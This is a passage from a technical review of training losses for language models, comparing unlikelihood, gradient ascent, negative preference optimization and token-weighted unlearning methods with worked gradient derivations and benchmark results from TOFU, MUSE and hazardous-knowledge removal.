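The method nonetheless improved mathematical reasoning. Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on competition problems without using the correct answers. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose by 2.3 percentage points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 for the one with 4 billion and 6.0 for the one with 8 billion. Training each model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the solution raised it by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3 points. The 4-billion-parameter model also used expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" 7.5 times per response, up from 3.6.

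These gains probably came from tokens about which the model was uncertain, since the loss has little effect on the others. It is also unclear how well the gate finds errors. Irrelevant Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as careless prompts, although they don't identify a particular mistake. Pei and colleagues also found that the gate's average value was 2.6 to 3.5 times as large on "style" tokens, such as punctuation, connectives and common function words, as on mathematical tokens, depending on the prompt. That was better than the ratio of 3.9 for a weighting based on entropy, but the gate still gave more weight to the tokens it was meant to filter out.

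Removing the anchor caused a collapse. The model moved far from the reference, its distance fluctuated, and the average gate value dropped sharply around step 120. A bounded penalty doesn't guarantee stable training, because many small updates in the same direction can still move a model far from the reference. The ablation tests the anchor, not the sigmoid, so it doesn't show whether ordinary unlikelihood with the same gate would have been unstable.

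### Confident tokens can still be wrong

Shrinking the updates on all confident tokens assumes that few of them need correcting. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this while training a small student model to match a larger teacher on text the student had written. About 72% of the student's tokens had a probability above 0.9, and training only on these tokens still improved the student substantially.

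Their loss treats each token as a yes-or-no prediction. If the student gives the token a probability p and the teacher gives it q, the loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The second term is unlikelihood weighted by 1 − q. The gradient on the token's logit is q × −(1 − p) from the first term plus (1 − q) × p from the second, which simplifies to p − q. If the student gives Sydney a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the push down is 0.94. If both give a comma 0.99, there is no push. The usual loss for this kind of training multiplies the difference in log-probabilities by 1 − p, which would reduce the push on Sydney to 0.03.

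With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the new loss gave an average accuracy of 51.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.4% for the usual loss. Three other student-teacher pairings gained between 1.0 and 2.1 points. In one measurement, tokens with confidence above 0.9 supplied 39% of the gradient on the logits, up from 1.4% with the usual loss, but the gradient over the whole model was only 23% larger (9.99 compared with 8.14). When Cao and colleagues rescaled the loss to remove that difference, accuracy was 52.6%. The large gradients on confident tokens therefore did not make the overall gradient explode, and the improvement did not come merely from larger steps. The method requires a teacher that can identify which confident tokens are wrong.

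### Few tokens in the right places

Welleck and colleagues tested how much the choice of penalized tokens matters. They penalized a random share of the tokens the model had generated, rather than those in repeated phrases, and then generated text by picking the most likely token at each step.

| Words penalized | Duplicate four-word sequences | Different words used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 10,600 |
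| Words in repeated phrases | 13.0% | 12,700 |
| Random 10% | 25.3% | 9,900 |
| Random 90% | 43.4% | 5,300 |

Penalizing a random 10% of the words helped, perhaps because many of them belonged to repetitions. Penalizing 90% left repetition as common as before and halved the model's vocabulary. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once, penalizing 90% of the words reduced repetition from 49.5% to 23.1%, so the damage also depends on how the model generates text.

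Tuan and Wang recommend unlikelihood when lowering the probability of the bad response matters nearly as much as raising that of the good one, and when the two responses share few tokens. A trainer who can locate the mistake can also use unlikelihood on responses that differ by a single word. In the Sydney sentence, the trainer would penalize only the last position and apply cross-entropy on "Canberra" there, so that the probability doesn't go to "Melbourne". If the trainer knows only that a 10,000-token solution ends in a wrong answer, applying unlikelihood to the whole text will mostly penalize sound steps and ordinary grammar.

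## Why does gradient ascent collapse a model, and what does negative preference optimization change?

Gradient ascent collapses a model because it lowers the probability of unwanted text most forcefully after the model has already forgotten it, and nothing in the loss stops it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the same update by a weight that shrinks as the text's probability falls below its starting value. This limits updates on text the model has already forgotten, but updates remain weak on text the model is confident about, as in gradient ascent. NPO clearly outperformed gradient ascent in 2024 tests. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 rank it anywhere from near the top to near the bottom, and in one of them it also collapsed the model.

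### Running the training backwards

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people request deletion of their personal data, some of which a language model may have memorized. The forget set contains the examples to remove, and the retain set contains the data on which the model's behavior should stay the same. The surest method is to train a new model on the retain set alone. Retraining a large language model is too expensive, so researchers mainly use retrained models as a standard for comparison in small experiments. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model behaves as though it had never been trained on the forget set.

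Gradient ascent raises the loss that training reduced on the forget set, and in the earlier example with two possible answers, this undoes the training. Cross-entropy takes about 103 time units to raise an answer from 50% to 99%, and gradient ascent takes the same 103 to bring it back, starting with the part that training covered last and most slowly. But gradient ascent doesn't slow down at 50%, because the loss contains no information about where training began. Real training is also harder to undo, because it mixes the forget set with other data and later steps build on parameters that the forget set has already changed.

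### A loss without a floor

For a prompt x and an unwanted response y, gradient ascent minimizes

L = log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives the response. As this probability approaches zero, the loss goes to minus infinity. Reducing it from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by 6.9, as much as reducing it from 0.99 to about 0.001. The first reduction has no practical use, yet gradient ascent makes it much faster, because its gradient weight on each token is 1 − p.

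Suppose a forget set contains 100 one-word answers. The model has forgotten 90 of them, which now each have a probability of 0.001, but still gives each of the other 10 a probability of 0.99. The forgotten answers have a total gradient weight of 89.9 and the remembered ones have 0.1, so almost all of the update goes toward making the forgotten answers even less likely.

When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent alone on a Llama 2 chat model, its general ability soon fell to zero. For a few steps the model became more like one retrained without the data to be forgotten, but then it moved past that point and wrote gibberish. This overshooting is also a failure to forget properly, because a retrained model still gives the right answer some probability, having learned the usual wording of similar answers. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured a typical probability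 of about 0.15 per token for answers that a retrained model had never seen. A model that gives them practically zero probability is therefore easy to tell apart from one that never learned them.

Most versions of gradient ascent add cross-entropy on the retain set, a combination known as gradient difference. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) calls the balance between the two fragile, and the gradient weights may explain why. Suppose a common word follows the same words in the forget and retain sets. Cross-entropy raises the word's probability p with a weight of 1 − p, and gradient ascent lowers it with a weight of α(1 − p), where α is the relative strength of the forget loss. The difference, (1 − α)(1 − p), has the same sign at every probability, so the word stays likely if α is below 1 and its probability falls towards zero if α is above 1. Gradient ascent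 and cross-entropy therefore have no balance point at an intermediate probability, whereas unlikelihood and cross-entropy do.

### Dropping the chosen response

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. For each response, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, here the model before unlearning. In the version they start from, the DPO loss is

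−(1/β) log σ(β log r(chosen) − β log r(rejected))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a positive constant. An answer from the forget set can serve as the rejected response, but unlearning often has no chosen one. The researchers dropped the chosen term and doubled the loss:

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The two forms are equal because σ(−x) = 1/(1 + e^x). Unlike gradient ascent's loss, this loss cannot fall below zero. With β = 0.1, it starts at 13.9, where r = 1, so it can fall by at most 13.9.

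Differentiating with respect to log π gives the weight by which NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent update:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β) = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the current and the reference model. The doubling makes the weight 1 at the start, and the weight shrinks as the response becomes less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) writes NPO equivalently as gradient ascent multiplied by this weight, which is held constant during differentiation.

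| Fall in the response's log-probability | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.000000004 |
| 50 | 0.013 | effectively 0 |

With β = 0.1, a response whose log-likelihood has fallen by 20 still has a weight of about 0.24, although it has become roughly 500 million times less likely. As β approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 for longer, and NPO turns into gradient ascent. For small β, r^β is about 1 + β log r, so the loss is approximately (2/β) log 2 + log r. The first term is a constant, and the second is gradient ascent's loss minus another constant, so the two losses have nearly the same gradient.

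The right β depends on response length. If the log-probability of a 100-token response falls by 20, a typical token's probability drops from 0.9 to about 0.74. In a one-word answer, a single token accounts for the whole fall of 20. In the forget set of 100 one-word answers, NPO with β = 1 raises the remembered answers' share of the gradient weight from 0.1% to more than a third, while β = 0.1 raises it only to 0.2%.

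The fading weight also creates the balance point that gradient difference lacks. Suppose the shared word from the earlier example is a whole response and α is 2. Gradient ascent would drive its probability towards zero, but under NPO with β = 1 the two pushes cancel once w falls to 0.5, which happens when the word has a third of its starting probability. But the fading weight makes removal weaker. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two methods and found that gradient ascent removed the unwanted data more strongly.

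### Linear and logarithmic drift

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO drifts far more slowly in a simple case. Their model is a logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of its input features and turns it into the probability of one of two answers. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- There are no more forget examples than features, and the examples are linearly independent.
- The examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so training on one hardly affects the others.
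- The starting weights are bounded, and the examples are neither too small nor too large.
- Training uses plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of at most 1 for NPO.

The model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps t under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to log(1 + ct) under NPO, where c is a constant. The constants depend on β, among other things.

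The theorem describes drift and doesn't measure damage to the model. Its distance counts only changes in the model's scores on the forget examples, and its right-angle assumption removes most of the interference by which unlearning harms a real network. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the researchers' experiments with language models used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step. Their small two-class experiment, with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, gives some direct evidence about damage. Under gradient ascent, predictions on the retained data kept moving further from those of a retrained model, even with a retain loss. Under NPO with a retain loss, the gap grew slowly and then levelled off.

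### The same slow start

The two-answer example shows what the weight does over a whole run. From the same start at 0.99 and with β = 1, the wrong answer's logit z changes at the rate

dz/dt = −2p (1 − p) / (p + 0.99)

Integrating gives

1.49z + 0.995e^z − 0.495e^(−z) = 105.3 − t

The table compares this run with gradient ascent and with a numerical solution for β = 0.1.

| Loss | Time to 50% | Time to 1% | Logit at time 200 | Logit at time 1,000 |
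|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 103 | 108 | −96 | −896 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 103 | 109 | −29 | −52 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 105 | 161 | −5.2 | −7.5 |

Both versions of NPO prevent gradient ascent's runaway updates at low probability, but no choice of β speeds up the start. NPO multiplies gradient ascent's update by a weight that exceeds 1 only if the response becomes more likely than it was before unlearning, so until then NPO pushes no harder than gradient ascent. With β = 1, NPO's gradient on the wrong answer peaks at 0.35, when the answer's probability is about 0.41. At a probability of 0.99, when the model is most confident in the mistake, the gradient is 0.01. Unlikelihood brings the same answer down to 50% in 5.6 time units.

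### Forgetting authors who never existed

The main early evidence for NPO comes from *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Earlier training could not have included these invented people, so a retrained model is easy to produce by fine-tuning on only the remaining authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* describes TOFU as the de facto standard test for language-model unlearning.

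TOFU measures forgetting with a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers to a question divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the true one, after adjusting for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A value near 0 means the two models are easy to tell apart, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine results on the retained authors, real authors and facts about the world, so one very low result greatly lowers the whole score.

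A high p-value is weaker evidence when there are few questions. Forgetting 1% of the authors involves 40 questions, while forgetting 10% involves 400, and a test on 40 questions misses differences that a test on 400 would find. This may partly explain why the 1% task looks easier.

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference and two other methods on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. When the models had to forget 1% of the data, no method raised forget quality above 0.05, even after ten epochs. When they had to forget more, forget quality rose in some runs, but the models became unusable, and some wrote gibberish after two epochs. One Llama model, asked about an invented author's next career move, answered "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". That model had been trained with a KL penalty meant to keep its predictions on retained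 data from changing. Gradient difference did the most damage to answers on topics close to the forget set. Answers about the retained authors got worse first, then answers about real authors, while answers about general facts hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, averaging over five runs:

- At 1%, some of the older methods passed 0.05, while the NPO variants came close to a perfect score. Gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply.
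- At 5%, only the NPO methods passed.
- At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss combined meaningful forgetting with good model utility.
- At 20% and 30%, NPO with a retain loss was again the only method to pass. At 50% it reached only about 0.001.
- With a heavier retain loss, it passed 0.05 at both 50% and 90%, with a model utility above 0.55.

The comparison uses each method's best epoch. This makes gradient ascent look better than it would in practice, because a developer without a retrained model can't tell when to stop, and the researchers found no pattern in when the best epoch occurred. NPO's forget quality reached a plateau and stayed there.

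The models also failed in different ways. After gradient ascent, they repeated words or wrote nonsense. Models trained to answer "I don't know", or trained using DPO with such answers as the chosen responses, also claimed ignorance of common knowledge. NPO with a retain loss produced fluent answers in the usual style but with wrong facts, much as a retrained model would. This is close to ideal for privacy, but users may mistake the invented facts for real ones.

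### SimNPO: an absolute stopping point

Fan and colleagues, including three of NPO's four inventors, attribute NPO's remaining weaknesses to the reference model. The weight starts at 1 for every response, regardless of how well the model has learned it, so NPO's first epoch resembles gradient ascent and reduces utility considerably. Forgetting was also uneven. In the 5% task, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers, 0.58 on the shorter half, and close to zero on the answers the model had memorized most strongly. The factor 1 − p, which NPO inherits from gradient ascent, probably contributed to the near-zero result because it is smallest on those answers.

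Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the comparison with a reference model by the response's average log-probability per token. For a response of n tokens, the loss is

L = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/n) log π − γ)

The margin γ can demand stricter forgetting, but the researchers usually set it to 0 because raising it costs utility faster. If g is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the weight on the gradient-ascent update is then

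(1/n) × 2g^β / (1 + g^β)

In SimNPO's gradient weight, the factor 1/n stops long responses from dominating the update. The other factor depends on g, the response's current average per-token likelihood. With β = 3.5, this factor is 0.98 when g is 0.99, 0.82 at 0.9, 0.16 at 0.5 and 0.0006 at 0.1. It fades at about the same value of g for all responses, whereas NPO's weight fades according to how far each response has fallen from its starting likelihood.

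SimNPO doesn't fix the slow start either. With this β, the two-answer run would take about 117 time units to reach 50%, and more than a million to reach 1%. Stopping so early suits a benchmark in which the retrained model still gives the answers a typical probability of 0.15, but is less suitable for a developer who needs to make one dangerous answer practically impossible.

Fan and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU's 5% task and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. In the table, "retained authors" is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, and the MUSE columns show scores for knowledge the model should have kept.

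| Model | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | Retained authors | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 39.7 | 48.3 |

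SimNPO did better than NPO on every measure here, but the utility scores understate the damage from both methods. Utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 or 0.58, depending on the method, while the quality of answers about retained authors fell by nearly half. On the news articles, NPO lowered the score for knowledge that should have been removed by only about a tenth, from 62.9 to 56.9, and the model lost about a third of the knowledge it should have kept. SimNPO lowered the removal score to 44.8, closer to the retrained model's 33.3. Its unlearning was also harder to reverse when the researchers trained the model on a fifth of the forgotten answers.

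### NPO and SimNPO in 2025 and 2026

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) both remain in standard use. *CurvDelta* (2026) includes them among its unlearning objectives, and *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) pairs NPO with reinforcement learning meant to restore the skills that unlearning damages. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found NPO relatively stable on models that handle both images and text, but less effective than their own method of switching off selected neurons.

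The ranking of the two methods depends heavily on the test. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and smaller model, and gave each method 27 tuning trials. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one under attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data.

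| Model | Utility | Forgetting | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Retrained | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

SimNPO came first, with almost the same forgetting score as the retrained model. NPO forgot more than the retrained model did, which made its answers suspiciously improbable and ruined its privacy score. Leaving out the privacy score reverses the order, with gradient difference at 0.87, NPO at 0.68 and SimNPO at 0.48. But this version rewards forgetting more than the retrained model, so the first ranking is the better guide when the goal is to imitate that model. The first ranking may still place NPO too low, because the researchers chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, which favours settings that forget too much.

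Two papers from 2026 found NPO and SimNPO more evenly matched. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found that NPO, SimNPO and the related method AltPO gave the best trade-off between forgetting and utility on ordinary TOFU questions. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO were about equally unlikely to reproduce the original answers in the 10% task. On paraphrased questions, however, the score for remaining knowledge was 41.0 after NPO and 57.4 after SimNPO, where lower is better. SimNPO's early stop is an advantage for privacy, but it may have left more knowledge that a reworded question could retrieve.

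Making a model forget invented authors is relatively easy, because it learned about them in a short, separate round of fine-tuning. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models that were supposed to have lost hazardous biological knowledge, which is spread throughout their original training. The table shows the side effects on a general knowledge test (MMLU), instruction following, and a set of questions about the world. RMU, included for comparison, steers the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random direction instead of raising the loss.

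| Model | MMLU | Instructions followed | World questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 58.5 | 99.0% | 1,591 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 43.7 | 0.0% | 53 |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 49.5 | 95.4% | 1,332 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 57.5 | 98.4% | 1,597 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 63.8 | 100.0% | 1,720 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 50.6 | 76.4% | 519 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 55.8 | 0.8% | 39 |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) caused the first model to collapse, and SimNPO caused the second to collapse. On Zephyr, NPO did about as badly as gradient difference, which also scored 0% on instructions and answered 53 questions. The models assigned extremely high probability to a few irrelevant tokens and repeated them.

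When a response becomes much less likely than it was under the reference model, r^β goes to zero, and so do NPO's loss, (2/β) log(1 + r^β), and its gradient. Gu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they explain NPO's failure by saying that its loss grows without limit, as gradient ascent's does. Their experiment doesn't isolate the actual cause. They downloaded the NPO and SimNPO models ready-made, so other people's choices of β, learning rate and retain data may account for part of the damage. Some of it may also occur early in training, since NPO is nearly identical to gradient ascent until the unwanted text has become much less likely, and a model can suffer serious harm before then. NPO and SimNPO also apply one weight to a whole passage, so while that weight is high, they make the ordinary words of a biology paper less likely along with the dangerous ones.

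## Can a separate weight for each token make unlearning more precise?

A separate weight for each token can make unlearning more precise, but most published weights depend only on the token's probability, which is a poor guide to whether the token carries the unwanted fact. These weights help mainly by shrinking the updates as each token becomes unlikely. In the one experiment that tests the two effects separately, correctly labeling the important tokens helped about as much as shrinking the updates, and doing both worked far better than either alone. Weighting the unwanted tokens doesn't control what the model writes instead, which is often the same fact in other words.

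Unlearning an answer in TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, may require removing only a small part of it. In "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", only "English" answers a question about which language she writes in. Negative preference optimization (NPO) nevertheless multiplies every token's gradient by the same weight, which shrinks as the whole answer becomes less likely.

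The fading can begin when the model has unlearned only the words around the answer. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of each of the first five words of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" from 0.95 to 0.5 but leaves Sydney at 0.99. The sentence is now about 25 times less likely, and with β = 1, NPO's multiplier drops from 1 to 0.08. This reduces the push on Sydney from 0.01 to 0.0008, although the model has not unlearned the answer.

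### Weighted gradient ascent and the G-effect

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* proposes weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's loss by a power of its own probability:

L = Σ p^α log p

If the software holds p^α constant when it computes the gradient, the gradient weight is p^α (1 − p). Setting α to 0 gives ordinary gradient ascent. A larger α makes the update shrink sooner as a token becomes less likely.

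The paper attributes the damage from gradient ascent to a factor of 1/p in its gradient, where p is the probability the model gives the token. This factor exceeded 10^17 after about 30 steps, but softmax cancels it in the gradient on the logit. The damage comes from tokens the model has already forgotten, because their logits still receive a gradient of nearly 1. Weighting each token by p^α corrects this by shrinking the gradient as p falls.

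To compare losses, the paper defines the G-effect as the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the model's ordinary loss on some set of data. A small training step changes the ordinary loss by roughly minus the learning rate times the G-effect. A good unlearning method should therefore have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set, where the loss should rise, and a G-effect of zero or more on the retained data.

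Gradient ascent always has a negative G-effect on the forget set. Its G-effect on the retained data is also negative whenever the two sets' ordinary gradients point in similar directions. In a run of about 60 steps on Llama-2-7B, removal of the forget set outweighed damage to the retained data until roughly step 20. After that, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the damage to the retained data was similar or greater. The G-effect was largest in the network's early layers. Because the G-effect describes only one small step, it can't predict the final model by itself.

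With α = 0.1, removal outweighed damage over the run. The researchers prefer small values like this because a large α ends the unlearning too early. But in their benchmark runs, they used an α of 5 or 7 with a KL penalty on retained data. They tuned these settings under a cap on lost performance, and that cap may have favoured weights that fade early.

In the earlier two-answer example, the wrong answer starts with a probability of 99%. With α = 0.1, weighted gradient ascent takes about 103 time units to lower it to 50%, the same as gradient ascent, and 110 to reach 1%. With α = 5, it takes about 157 units to reach 50% and about two billion to reach 1%. In practice, unlearning with α = 5 stops partway, and neither value speeds up the correction of a confident mistake.

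### Token-wise NPO

The same paper applies NPO's fading weight to each token separately. If a token had probability p₀ before unlearning and has p now, token-wise NPO gives it the gradient weight

W(p) = (1 − p) × 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

With a separate weight for each token, a changed word elsewhere in the sentence no longer weakens the update that lowers the probability of "Sydney". But every token's weight starts at 1, so the method limits how far each token's probability falls without selecting the important tokens. Another variant also multiplies this weight by p^α.

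The researchers inspected the multipliers and found no clear link to the tokens' meaning. In an answer about "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", some pieces of the prize's name got small multipliers, while the word "his" got a fairly large one.

Token-wise NPO still did much better than NPO on the main measure, extraction strength, which reflects how easily someone can recover the original answer from the model. It did worse on TOFU's statistical test, which compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰ for NPO, 10⁻¹⁶ for weighted gradient ascent and 10⁻³² for token-wise NPO, the same as before unlearning. All three methods fail the test, but NPO came closest to imitating the retrained model. The researchers were aiming for complete removal, which even a retrained model doesn't show.

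### Saturation and importance

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, distinguish between giving more weight to tokens the model hasn't yet forgotten (saturation) and to tokens that carry the key information (importance).

Saturation weighting multiplies the gradient-ascent update by p/(p + τ), usually with τ = 1. For importance weighting, four team members reviewed the TOFU answers by hand. Tokens that at least half of the reviewers marked as important got a fixed multiplier of 0.7, and the rest got 0.3. These fixed multipliers don't change how the gradient-ascent update varies with p, so a name the model has already forgotten still receives nearly its full update.

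The two criteria often conflict, because the marked tokens tended to be the less probable ones in each answer, while saturation favours probable tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that saturation works better overall and preserves more of the knowledge meant to be retained, while importance removes more of the unwanted answers. In their test of a combined weight on the 1% task, however, importance retained slightly more and saturation removed more, so which criterion is better at each probably depends on the settings.

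To avoid labelling by hand, the researchers replace importance with a power of 1 − p. Their method, SatImp, combines both criteria in the multiplier

p^5 × (1 − p)

Gradient ascent contributes another factor of 1 − p, which makes the gradient weight p^5 (1 − p)². This weight peaks at p = 0.71 and is only 0.0001 at p = 0.99, so SatImp concentrates on tokens with moderate to fairly high probability.

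The researchers also tested coarser weights by averaging the saturation weights over groups of tokens, whole responses or whole batches. Finer weights balanced forgetting and retention better, and averaging over responses or batches noticeably weakened forgetting. Training only on selected tokens worked less well than giving every token a graded weight.

The next table shows extraction strength for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% task in the two studies. Scores should be high for answers the model should retain and low for those it should forget. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* used a KL penalty on retained data, while the SatImp study used cross-entropy.

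| Method | Retained, KL penalty | Forgotten, KL penalty | Retained, cross-entropy | Forgotten, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.003 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.45 | 0.02 | – | – |
| SatImp | – | – | 0.67 | 0.01 |

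Weighted gradient ascent retained five times as much knowledge as NPO in the first study, but about the same amount in the second. It was better than NPO at removal in both. Much of its apparent advantage in retaining knowledge therefore depends on the rest of the training set-up.

### CALIBURN

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, try to push hardest on tokens the model still predicts confidently. They keep the form of NPO's loss but replace the reference model's probability with 1 − p:

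L = −log(1 − σ(β log(p / (1 − p))))

The software holds the 1 − p in the denominator constant when it computes the gradient, which gives the weight

W(p) = β (1 − p) × p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

The multiplier on the gradient-ascent update rises with p, but the update itself has a weight of 1 − p, so their product is small when p is near 1. The paper's conclusion that confident tokens get the strongest penalty considers only the multiplier. With β = 1, the loss has the same value as the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), but its gradient weight is p(1 − p) instead of p. Letting the gradient pass through the denominator would restore the full push on confident tokens.

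| Method | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Weighted gradient ascent, α = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighted gradient ascent, α = 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Token-wise NPO, β = 4, from 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Saturation, τ = 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
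| SatImp | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CALIBURN, β = 4 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Unlikelihood | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

All the methods designed for unlearning produce weak gradients at a confidence of 0.99. CALIBURN's figure is larger because of the factor β, which acts like a higher learning rate.

The CALIBURN experiments nevertheless support token-level weighting. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget the Harry Potter books using 132 questions and answers. The score for remaining knowledge fell from 40.0 to 0.7, while the MMLU score fell only from 60.5 to 59.1. With one weight for each response, the knowledge score was still 35.0. With token-level weights but a fixed reference model, which amounts to token-wise NPO apart from a constant factor, it was 21.2. Both variants lowered MMLU by less than half a point,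 so they may have removed less knowledge simply because they changed the model less.

CALIBURN also distinguished names from grammar better than its formula alone can explain. Before unlearning, the first token of "McGonagall" and the word "by" both had a probability of 0.998 in the examples examined. CALIBURN lowered the name token's probability by 48% and the preposition's by 3%. A weight that depends only on probability is the same for both tokens at the start, so the difference must come from the model and the data. The word "by" may have much more support from the model's other knowledge.

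CALIBURN had mixed results against other token-level methods. When used to remove hazardous biological knowledge without any retained data, it reduced accuracy on the unwanted questions to 28%, near the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered the MMLU score from 58 to 51. Weighted gradient ascent and SatImp reduced both scores to chance level. But CALIBURN lost more utility than weighted gradient ascent on TOFU's 5% task, and SatImp gave a slightly better overall balance on the Harry Potter task with a Qwen model.

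### Learning which tokens to forget

*Learning What to Forget* trains a small scorer to find the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge, based on how much forgetting each token conflicts with the retained data. For example, the model can forget the name of a prize without harming its other answers, but it can't forget how to use "the". The paper measures a token's conflict as the lowest combined loss from two goals, keeping good performance on retained data and minimizing the forget loss on that token.

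The proof assumes a clear gap in conflict, which is low for the set of fact-carrying tokens as a whole and high for each ordinary token. Under this assumption, if a trainer jointly chooses the model and a limited number of tokens to minimize the total loss, every chosen token carries the unwanted knowledge. The proof also requires the forget loss to have a minimum, which rules out plain gradient ascent.

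In practice, the method computes each token's score g, between 0 and 1, from the model's internal activations. Training alternates between updating the scorer and updating the model, and extra penalties push scores towards 0 or 1 and control their average. The forget loss for one token is

g × p^(βg) × log p

Here the gradient also passes through the power of p. For a token with g = 1, the gradient weight is p^β (1 − p) × (1 + β log p), which reaches zero at p = e^(−1/β). This is 0.37 for β = 1 and about 0.00005 for β = 0.1. Below that probability, the update makes the token more likely again. Weighted gradient ascent that treats the factor as a constant when taking the gradient slows down but never reverses.

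In a test on TOFU with labelled fact-carrying tokens, the learned scores ranked a labelled token above an ordinary one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Methods based on nouns, entropy or importance reached 67–68%. Saturation reached only 33%, because it gives high weights to predictable grammar.

Another experiment tested the choice of tokens separately from the shape of the loss. It used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 10% task, and GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, including answers to paraphrased questions. The score is the percentage reduction in unwanted knowledge minus the percentage loss of knowledge the model should keep.

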